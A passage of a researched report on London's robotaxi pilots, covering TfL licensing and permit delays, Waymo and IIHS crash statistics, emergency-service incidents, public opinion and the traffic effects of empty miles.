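In a London Assembly statement, Russell described the decision as an approval "for up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year". Every private hire vehicle licence lasts a year, but the limit of 15 is more unusual because TfL has no general power to cap private hire numbers. It has asked the government for that power, and Lord had told the committee in the spring that the total, some 130,000 vehicles, was heading towards "unsustainable" levels.

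TaxiPoint asked whether TfL had made a special arrangement for the pilot or had, for the first time, limited the size of a private hire fleet. EconoTimes reported that TfL said on 28 September it had cleared the vehicle modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. The limit may come from that clearance. If it does, TfL could limit other modified cars in the same way, but not the ordinary cars that make up nearly all of the trade.

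Siddartha Khastgir, one of the committee's witnesses, welcomed the decision. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, he argued that the immediate value of supervised rides was the safety evidence they could produce, because nobody could assume that technology tested elsewhere was ready for London. A fleet of 15 will gather that evidence slowly, and collisions alone will reveal little while a driver is there to prevent them. Records of how often and why drivers had to take over would be more useful.

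Russell said the committee still had many questions about protecting passengers and would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at this stage.

### The launch on 3 September

More than 100,000 people had joined Uber's list of interested customers in about eight weeks by the time TfL granted the licences. The service opened to the public on 3 September with 12 cars. Uber's app also has about 45,000 other licensed drivers in London (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*), so few people on the list can have quickly had a ride in one of the 12 cars.

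Anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be matched with one of the autonomous cars at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before the autonomous one arrives. Passengers unlock the doors and start the trip from the Uber app, and a screen inside shows the planned route, according to Wayve's announcement (2026).

Wayve called this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Russell had said in August that the cars would run "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode". Both descriptions are defensible, because the system is designed to do the driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but the person at the wheel is legally the driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) recounts that a Bloomberg journalist who took a ride that week described hands hovering over the steering wheel.

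The launch gave Wayve its first commercial journeys anywhere. Waymo could presumably start with supervised rides too, if TfL approved its modified Jaguars and it used licensed private hire drivers. However, it had announced a service with no human driver.

### Why driverless rides did not arrive as planned

The government opened the permit scheme on 15 May, roughly meeting its spring timetable, but it had no power to make companies ready to use it. When Uber and Wayve launched, Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, said the approval process for removing the driver was "still playing out" and that it was unclear how long it would take, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

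TfL had not published its guidance on consent either. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October that TfL had promised this guidance but given no date. Khan had said in December 2025 that TfL would base its consent on whether an application supported the objectives of the Mayor's Transport Strategy, but he did not say how many cars TfL would accept or what data it would want.

Anonymous sources blamed TfL for the delay, telling the *Financial Times* that it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley, who spent two weeks talking to current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers, thought the causes were more complicated and attributed the delay to infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall.

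Of these explanations, the missing guidance has the most public evidence, because the committee confirmed that it was missing. It is harder to judge how much this mattered. The law does not require TfL to publish guidance before a company applies, so a company in a hurry could have applied in May. But a refusal would have ended its application, so it had good reason to wait until it knew what TfL wanted.

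The technology must also account for some of the delay. Waymo's system had been driving on London's streets for only about a month when the permit scheme opened, and its cars still had to pass the Vehicle Certification Agency's assessment. The claims about infighting and party politics are much harder to check because they concern private dealings inside TfL and City Hall.

### Whether anyone has applied for a permit

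On 24 July techUK wrote that self-driving passenger services would be a reality in London that year, pending TfL's approval of "the pilot applications now under consideration". This wording suggests that companies had already applied for APS permits, but other reports suggest they had not. Popa wrote on 4 September that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London, and Charles Wright reported in mid-October that none of the three ventures had formally applied.

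techUK may have meant the private hire licences for Wayve's cars, which TfL granted less than two weeks later. That would fit its reference to TfL's approval, because companies send their APS applications to the DVSA. It may also have been counting early talks with TfL as applications.

No application had been publicly reported by early December, although a company could have applied without announcing it. Even if one had, very little time remained for a driverless launch in 2026, because TfL's six weeks to decide on consent could run into January.

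## Evidence on road safety and emergency services

No company has yet run a driverless passenger service in London, so most of the evidence on how safe one would be comes from the United States, and most of that concerns Waymo. In its April announcement about driving in London, Waymo said its American cars had been in 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places. The London Assembly Transport Committee called the operators' safety claims "bold" and was unconvinced that they would hold on London's complex roads.

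### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

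| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
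| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges reflect only random variation in Waymo's crashes. They are calculated as if the human figures were exact, so they leave out any error in the comparison itself.

The figure for all injuries is the most reliable because it is based on many crashes, while the figure for serious injuries is based on about three. That count could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to identify serious injuries and leaves a crash unclassified until it has the report. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to about 91 per cent, which would still be large.

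The hardest part is estimating how often human drivers crash. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore starts from police records and assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

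Waymo also tries to compare its cars with human drivers in similar conditions. It leaves out freeways, counts only passenger vehicles, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

The reductions vary by type of crash. At intersections, where a robotaxi can prevent some crashes by not running red lights, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, which a robotaxi can do much less to prevent when it is the vehicle in front, the figures were 88 and 169.

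An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported that it found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists. The results have barely changed now that the data cover nearly five times the mileage, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

In September, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between the injury crashes expected under a human benchmark and the injury crashes that occurred, assuming one injured person per crash. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the benchmark being right.

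### What other researchers found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes, reading descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

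They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas. According to Collision Repair Mag, the cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledged that the method is subjective, and they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. But the result is similar even though the method is different. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

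Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, which is probably the most like London of the four cities. Lewinsky pointed out in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception to the overall pattern.

Waymo's own figures are very different, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 per cent fewer in Austin. The two sets of figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash. The institute also compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. If those districts are busier, this method would understate the robotaxis' safety, which could explain part of the gap in San Francisco. Even so, anyone who quotes the 90 per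 cent figure to Londoners should also mention the 35 per cent figure.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted another limitation of the IIHS study: robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Waymo responds that its injury figures include everyone involved, inside or outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

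Researchers can also use insurance claims to address the problem of unreported crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with recent models with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones. The research is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

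*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, without using mileage. This method cannot show which kind of car crashes more often overall, but the results fit Waymo's finding that the largest reductions are in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

None of these crash rates applies to Wayve or Baidu. Teoh and colleagues calculated rates only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires American companies to do so. Wayve's cars in London have always had a person at the wheel, so a low crash count would reflect the driver as well as the system.

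One company's safety record is a poor guide to another's. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as its rival Waymo. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise's programme shut down. TfL would need separate evidence from each applicant.

### The objections the committee heard

The London Assembly summarised the dispute before the June hearing on safety. Supporters say autonomous cars crash less often, while sceptics say the comparisons with human drivers are misleading and the cars have not driven enough miles to judge their safety. The studies above answer much of this for injury crashes in the American cities where Waymo operates, but they do less to answer what witnesses told the committee.

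Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, questioned the operators' safety claims. According to *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026), he described cars that drove so cautiously they got stuck in the road, and numerous problems with emergency vehicles. Christian Wolmar, a transport journalist and long-standing sceptic, argued that the companies define safety too narrowly, as avoiding collisions.

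Wolmar calls the companies' claims "flimsy in the extreme", which goes too far given the evidence on injuries. But he is right that crash rates omit some harms. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the harm to the patient appears in no crash statistics. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its car. If one of its cars braked suddenly and two cyclists behind it hit each other, the crash would not count. The human benchmark excludes such crashes too, so the omission biases the comparison only if robotaxis cause them more often than people do. The committee heard about hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres, so it is reasonable to ask whether they do, but nobody seems to have measured it.

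Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign was mainly worried about extra traffic, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of the 24 June hearing. Extra traffic also matters for safety, because a safer car can still add crashes if its passengers would otherwise have taken the Tube.

Waymo's response to this argument is weak. It says its service would have to raise total traffic by more than 80 per cent before it could increase the total number of crashes. But if every passenger came from public transport, each extra robotaxi mile would add a small risk of a crash without removing any existing risk.

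According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. They therefore reduce the total number of injury crashes if more than about 18 per cent of their miles, including empty miles, replace miles that people would have driven. A London service would probably meet this condition if it took many of its customers from Uber, and TfL could check whether it did.

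Siddartha Khastgir told the committee that the cars might detect some people, such as children or people from particular ethnic groups, less reliably than others. He said that regulators knew about the issue, and that the data used to train the systems had to represent the public, including differences in clothing and hairstyles.

Waymo's pedestrian figures include only seven injury crashes, far too few to show whether risk differs by age or ethnicity. A low average could hide a higher risk for a small group. Companies could test for this directly by measuring how early their systems detect different people, in recorded driving and on a test track, and TfL could ask to see the results.

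The operators defended their record at the same hearing. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo said its data had been peer reviewed and independently verified, and that its cars avoided human failings such as distraction and fatigue. Sarah Gates of Wayve emphasised testing, the use of several types of sensor and the British approval process.

### Whether the American results apply to London

According to Open Council Network, experts at the first hearing, on 9 June, accepted that there was some evidence of fewer serious crashes in American cities but doubted how far it applied to London. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) described the city's medieval layout as a maze of cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians who cross wherever they like. Wolmar gives the example of Holborn station, where hundreds of people cross the road all day, and predicts that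 a cautious car would never get through.

Safety depends more on whether an autonomous car can predict what people will do when they step out between buses or cycle through a narrow gap than on whether it can get through a crowd. A car stuck in a crowd is a nuisance but not necessarily dangerous. The system must also cope with driving on the left, where the dangerous turn across oncoming traffic is to the right.

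Waymo's results by city are the best available evidence that its record could travel.

| City | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only slightly higher there. If Waymo's system had much more trouble in difficult cities, its rate should differ more between the two. However, all five cities are American, and Waymo chose where in each one to operate.

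Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways because it had driven too little on them to draw conclusions. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the company temporarily stopped using freeways across the United States in November 2026 after a series of incidents. Few London robotaxi trips would need a motorway, but the suspension supports the committee's general point that a good record on one kind of road does not guarantee a good record on another.

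Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers may also be smaller in London. American roads have about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), while the British rate is roughly 0.5. If London's drivers had injury crashes half as often as the drivers in Waymo's American benchmark, and Waymo's cars did as well in London as they do now, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from the headline 82 per cent to about 64 per cent, which would still be a large improvement.

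Incidents on London's streets so far provide little evidence either way about safety. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car collided with an oncoming motorbike on the Old Kent Road while trying to leave a queue of traffic and turn right into a side street, according to O'Malley (2026) in an essay on robotaxis and congestion. Many people online treated a photograph of the scene as proof that the cars were dangerous. One crash cannot establish a rate, although this one involved a kind of turn that is different in Britain because traffic drives on the left. Assessing the crash requires knowing whether the system or the person was driving, and what each had seen.

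Companies could produce better evidence before any car drives without a safety driver. Each time a safety driver takes over, the company can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Waymo has already tested its system in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reported that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A similar study of serious crashes in London would test the system on London's junctions and road users. Ideally, an outside body would choose the cases.

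TfL would also need a benchmark for human drivers in the same parts of London, and insurers might help provide one. Waymo is working with Allianz Partners on insurance, claims and safety research for its planned services in London and Munich. If the companies published claims data for both robotaxis and ordinary cars, TfL could compare the two directly.

TfL could start with the American record and give more weight to London results as they build up. Insurers use this method, known as credibility weighting, when they have a lot of data from one place and little from another. It would favour a small pilot that grows only if its own results are good.

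### How far a fleet must drive to show it causes no more deaths

Injuries are common enough to compare, but Waymo does not report deaths separately because 271 million miles is still too little driving for a statistically significant comparison.

The statistical "rule of three" gives an idea of how far a fleet in Britain would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. It would have to cover the distance over which the human rate would produce three deaths on average. If the fleet's true rate were the same as the human rate, the chance of no deaths over that distance would be only about 5 per cent.

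Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. The distance needed is therefore:

3 ÷ (5 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 600 million miles

At a rate of four deaths per billion miles, the fleet would need to drive 750 million miles, and at six it would need 500 million. A single death would raise the requirement from 600 million miles to about 950 million.

The figure of 600 million miles may be too high because fatal crashes often involve more than one vehicle, so the rate at which a typical vehicle is involved in them is higher than the national rate of deaths per mile. If fatal crashes in Britain involved an average of 1.8 vehicles, as American crashes of all kinds do, the requirement would be closer to 330 million miles. That is still more than the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by the end of June 2026.

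London's fleets are far smaller than Waymo's, which TaxiPoint put at more than 3,000 vehicles. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. That works out at about 69,000 miles per car each year.

| London fleet | Miles in a year | Years to reach 600 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cars | about 1 million | about 580 |
| 100 cars | about 7 million | about 87 |

London's slow traffic would probably make this take even longer. The 15 supervised cars that TfL cleared would not count, because a person is responsible for driving them.

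No London pilot can therefore prove that robotaxis cause fewer deaths, and it would be unreasonable for TfL to demand such proof before giving consent. It would also be unreasonable for a company to present a year without a death as evidence of safety, because an ordinary fleet of 100 cars would probably have had no deaths either.

Injury crashes are a much better test. Over 7 million miles, human drivers would have about 26 injury crashes at Waymo's American benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars would have about five. Even if London's human rate were half the American one, human drivers would have 13, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A driverless fleet of 100 could produce useful evidence in a year, but a fleet of 15 would drive too few miles to do so, because human drivers would have only about four injury crashes over the same distance at the American rate, and perhaps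 two at half that rate.

### The legal standard and the demand for greater reassurance

The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to draw up safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A similar test applies during the pilots.

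The standard resembles the one in careless driving law, which also compares driving with that of a competent and careful driver. It works well for judging a particular manoeuvre after a crash, but it sets no numerical threshold, and nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers travel.

Beating Waymo's main benchmark does not automatically meet the legal standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its system's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. But it says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because it does not know how far they drive.

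The size of the difference still helps Waymo's case. To beat its cars, a careful driver would need to have less than about a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. That would be difficult, because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones. The evidence makes it likely that Waymo's cars meet the standard in its American cities. For London, and for the other two ventures, the Vehicle Certification Agency will have to rely much more on its own tests and on each company's safety case.

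The committee thought the public wanted more reassurance about driverless vehicles than about ordinary ones, and that applications should provide it. Waymo argues that a stricter standard could lead to more deaths if it delayed a car that was already safer than human drivers. It cites the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found through modelling that early deployment could prevent more harm than waiting for a better system.

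That argument is strongest once a company has shown that its cars are safer on the roads in question. It also assumes that early deployment does not damage public trust. Teoh and colleagues noted that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down entire programmes. Because only small pilots are on offer in London, a few months' delay would prevent very few injuries, while a badly handled crash could set the technology back for years.

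### What Londoners told YouGov

The committee based its view of public opinion partly on its June YouGov survey, in which 42 per cent opposed robotaxis, 29 per cent supported them and 29 per cent took neither side. The gap between opponents and supporters is too wide to be explained by sampling error, since a survey of about 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about three percentage points.

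Asked what worried them about using the cars, people most often chose the following, according to London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026):

- how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48 per cent);
- road danger (41 per cent);
- system or technical failure (39 per cent).

Only 29 per cent of the Londoners surveyed said they were likely to use robotaxis, and 17 per cent trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount with personal data. The published summary gives results for Londoners as a whole, so it does not show whether opposition was stronger among groups such as older people or cyclists.

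Caroline Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" and said the Department for Transport (DfT) and TfL should take it seriously. The survey is good evidence that companies have not yet persuaded Londoners, but it does not show that the cars are unsafe. Almost none of the respondents can have ridden in one in London, because the supervised service did not open until September. Opinion could shift in either direction as people see more of the cars.

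Crash statistics are least informative about the most common worry, which is how the cars would cope with roadworks, emergency services and attempts at sabotage. The committee member Neil Garratt asked about this at the 9 June hearing. There are already many examples of such situations in America.

### Encounters with emergency crews

Some of the most serious cases involve robotaxis blocking emergency responders. In Dallas, a Waymo car obstructed responders for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion, and a remote worker added to the delay by asking a police officer for identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). In Austin, another Waymo car blocked an ambulance on an emergency call. City officials called a public safety meeting, which Waymo declined to attend, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance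 in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). Both accounts are AI-generated summaries, so some details may be wrong, and neither establishes that the delay made anyone's injuries worse.

Robotaxis have also driven into places they should have avoided. In Los Angeles, one entered the scene of a police standoff and passed a suspect who was being arrested. The police said it did not affect the arrest. Waymo said the car was there for only about 15 seconds and that the company learned from such unusual events (Vince, *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene*). In San Francisco, a video published in November 2026 showed a Waymo car trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*).

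A fleet can also fail in many places at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A human driver who breaks down blocks one street, but dozens of robotaxis stopping for the same reason could block several routes to a hospital or fire just when crews are busiest.

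Leong (2026) reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that NHTSA, the federal regulator, criticised the industry that same month for impeding emergency services and treated this as a continuing problem that developers had to fix. It is still hard to say how common these incidents are. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, and human drivers also park across fire station exits and freeze in front of ambulances. Nobody can say which is worse without a count of incidents per mile for both. But a fire crew can usually shout at a driver to move, whereas with a robotaxi it may first have to reach the right person in a remote control room.

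In April 2026 a Waymo test car drove through a police cordon in Harlesden, London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. LBC reported that officers spoke to the person in the car before it reversed away. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026) notes that a human was driving the car manually at the time. The incident is therefore not evidence of how well the system recognises police tape, though it raises questions about how Waymo trained its staff. Wolmar also mentions an incident with ambulances in London but gives no details.

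Waymo says it is investing in its British team partly to strengthen its relationships with the emergency services. Good relationships should help with planned events and training, but they would not have been enough in Dallas, where the problem was that a remote worker did not know whether to trust the officer on the line.

### What the committee wants TfL to require

Wright reported that the committee wants TfL to use its guidance on consent to set strict safety standards, require comprehensive data-sharing, and strengthen arrangements between operators, the police and other emergency services. In her foreword, Russell wrote that the guidance must require clear plans for "efficient interactions with emergency services". She said the committee had heard evidence of "disjointed" interactions, but no convincing proposals for passengers facing assault, a medical emergency or coercion.

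The American incidents suggest that a clear plan would need to give emergency crews one number that reaches someone able to move the car, and commit the operator to a maximum response time. The police and the operator should agree beforehand how officers will prove their identity. Crews also need to know how to move a car themselves if the connection fails, and control rooms need a quick way to tell every operator to keep its cars out of a street.

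TfL could ask each company to demonstrate all of this in an exercise with the London Fire Brigade, the London Ambulance Service and the Metropolitan Police before it consents. It could also ask for a record of each time a car delays an emergency crew, the length of the delay and the fleet's mileage. The DVSA can act against a permit over unacceptable delays to emergency workers, but it will find it difficult to judge them without these records.

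## Evidence on congestion and public transport

In her foreword to the London Assembly Transport Committee's report, Caroline Russell said London's congestion was growing and warned that driverless cars could delay buses or "snarl up a busy junction". Andy Lord, TfL's Commissioner, told a conference in April that TfL had to balance the safety benefits against "the risk of further increasing congestion". Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* (2026) took this to mean that TfL would permit the cars only if congestion did not rise, but nothing it quoted from Lord was that firm.

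### How robotaxis add traffic

A private car is mostly on the road when its owner wants to go somewhere, but a robotaxi also drives empty between customers. After dropping someone off, it may park, circle, move to a district where the company expects more bookings, or return to a depot to charge. It then drives to the next pick-up point.

Depot location affects how far autonomous cars drive empty. Waymo has run its San Francisco service mostly from one depot in the south-east of the area it serves, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), so a car that finishes a trip on the far side of the city has a long empty drive to its charger. In Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026), Awad Abdelhalim, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contrasted this with Uber and Lyft, whose drivers start from home and so begin the day spread out.

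Robotaxis also add traffic when their passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken a bus. The bus runs anyway, so the entire robotaxi trip is extra traffic, including the distance driven without a passenger. In April, experts told Streetsblog (2026) that this was the more likely outcome in New York.

Autonomous cars sometimes stop when they should not. According to Wolmar, Jeff Tumlin blamed such over-cautious cars for much of the increase in San Francisco's congestion. Wolmar had cycled past a test car in London that was blocking a single-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader described a Waymo stopped by a plastic bag blowing in the wind. These accounts show that the problem exists, but nobody has published a count of such stops that would show how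 much delay they cause.

A car can also block a street while picking people up. If there is no free kerb space, it waits in a traffic lane, a cycle lane or a bus stop. On a London high street with one lane each way, a single waiting car can hold up a bus carrying 60 people. The same wait hardly matters on a wide American avenue at night.

### How they could reduce it

Robotaxis could cut traffic if strangers shared them, if households gave up their own cars, or if people used them to get to stations that are otherwise hard to reach. Households that gave up their cars would pay for each ride, so they would have a reason to walk or take the bus when that is cheaper. Car owners have little reason to leave the car at home because they have already paid most of its cost.

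The evidence for these benefits is much thinner than the evidence on empty miles. Waymo's Californian trips have carried an average of about 1.4 passengers, probably mostly people who were travelling together anyway. Earlier research that Abdelhalim cites suggests automation is unlikely to make car users more willing to share. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) reports more promising results from simulations of shared driverless shuttles in two parts of Atlanta, which found substantial potential to reduce both total and empty distance, especially with larger fleets. But a real operator would have to persuade people to share, which a simulation can simply assume they will do.

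### Waymo's empty miles in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage every quarter, split into miles spent waiting or repositioning, miles driven to a pick-up, and miles with a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, used these reports to analyse 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Passengers were aboard for about 54 per cent of the miles. The share was 36 per cent in the first month, then rose and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025.

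It has since risen a little further. The table compares the same three months of each year, using newer filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut. The 2026 figures are slightly less certain because Waymo withheld some values.

| April to June | Waiting or repositioning | Driving to a pick-up | With a passenger | Empty miles per trip | Miles with a passenger per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39% | 15% | 46% | 3.33 | 2.78 |
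| 2025 | 31% | 14% | 55% | 2.75 | 3.37 |
| 2026 | 26% | 15% | 59% | 2.74 | 3.93 |

The last two columns show that Waymo reduced empty driving per trip between 2024 and 2025. It barely reduced it over the following year, when the passenger share rose because people took longer trips. Abdelhalim links the longer trips to Waymo's expansion into the suburbs and onto freeways. A London fleet that mostly made short trips in the inner boroughs would not get the same increase.

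Most of the empty mileage comes from waiting and repositioning, not from driving to customers. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels. Streetsblog probably overstated the problem when it suggested that the cars were more or less driving around aimlessly. In July, it reported an analysis by the Sam Schwartz programme and the campaign group Open Plans, which estimated that Californian robotaxis spend about 58 per cent of their empty time parked (Streetsblog, 2026). The analysts doubted that the cars would find as many spaces in New York. Parking is also scarce in inner London, where the boroughs control most of the kerbs, so their parking rules could affect empty mileage as much as the company's software does.

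Robotaxis in California do not obviously drive empty more than Uber does. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that conventional ride-hailing drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a paying passenger. In New York, however, the July analysis found that robotaxis would have a 14.8 per cent higher rate of empty driving than Uber and Lyft, so replacing one with the other would still increase traffic. If existing taxis made as many trips as before, 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day. To know which comparison applies in London, TfL would need to know what share of their miles the city's private hire vehicles drive empty.

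Abdelhalim told the *Financial Times* that empty miles could become a problem in Britain as fleets grew, as MIT News noted.

### From passenger miles to total traffic

Suppose a London fleet carries out 1,000 trips averaging four miles, and 41 per cent of its total mileage is empty, as in California in spring 2026. The cars drive 4,000 miles with passengers. Those miles are 59 per cent of the total, so:

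total miles = 4,000 ÷ (1 − 0.41) = about 6,780

The fleet drives 2,780 miles empty. Whether traffic rises, and by how much, depends on what the passengers would have done instead.

| How people would otherwise have made the 1,000 trips | Miles driven before | Miles driven by robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an Uber that is empty for 40% of its miles | 6,670 | 6,780 | +110 |
| In their own cars | 4,000 | 6,780 | +2,780 |
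| By bus, on foot or by cycle | 0 | 6,780 | +6,780 |

If half the passengers came from Uber, a quarter from their own cars and a quarter from buses, traffic from these journeys would rise by about 57%, from about 4,330 miles to 6,780. This mix is hypothetical, because nobody knows what it would be in London.

Cutting the empty share to 20 per cent would reduce the total to 5,000 miles. Cutting it to zero, which no taxi service could do, would reduce it to 4,000, the same as private cars. Better dispatching alone therefore cannot make robotaxis produce less traffic than the cars they replace, but sharing can. If every mile with passengers served two separate bookings, the fleet would drive about 3,390 miles, plus any detours needed for sharing, even if 41 per cent of its miles were still empty.

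### Traffic and transit in San Francisco

Average speeds on San Francisco's main roads and freeways fell by 4 to 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while Waymo was expanding quickly, according to a memo from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025). The agency's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) found that midweek traffic counts rose by 5 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

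The agency's figures cannot show that robotaxis were to blame. Traffic was still recovering from the pandemic and had reached only 92 per cent of its 2019 level. Waymo was also still small. By September 2025 its cars were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month across California, which Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* described as only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. Public transport speeds did not change between 2023 and 2025.

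The figures also do not show whether robotaxis took passengers from public transport. Ridership on Muni, the city's bus and tram network, was recovering but in spring 2025 was still at 72 per cent of its 2019 level. Without a comparison city or a survey of robotaxi passengers, there is no way to tell whether Waymo slowed the recovery.

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from YipitData, a commercial data firm that tracks emailed receipts. It followed 268 established Uber customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent for similar customers who never tried Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11 per cent.

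If that pattern is typical, most Waymo trips replaced journeys by car, bus or foot, or were journeys people would not otherwise have made, rather than replacing Uber trips. These trips all add more traffic than those in the first row of the table above. But this was a small group of unusually heavy Uber users, and people may try a new service because they are already travelling more. The pattern is a reason to study the question in London, but this evidence is too limited to settle it.

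#### The history of ride-hailing

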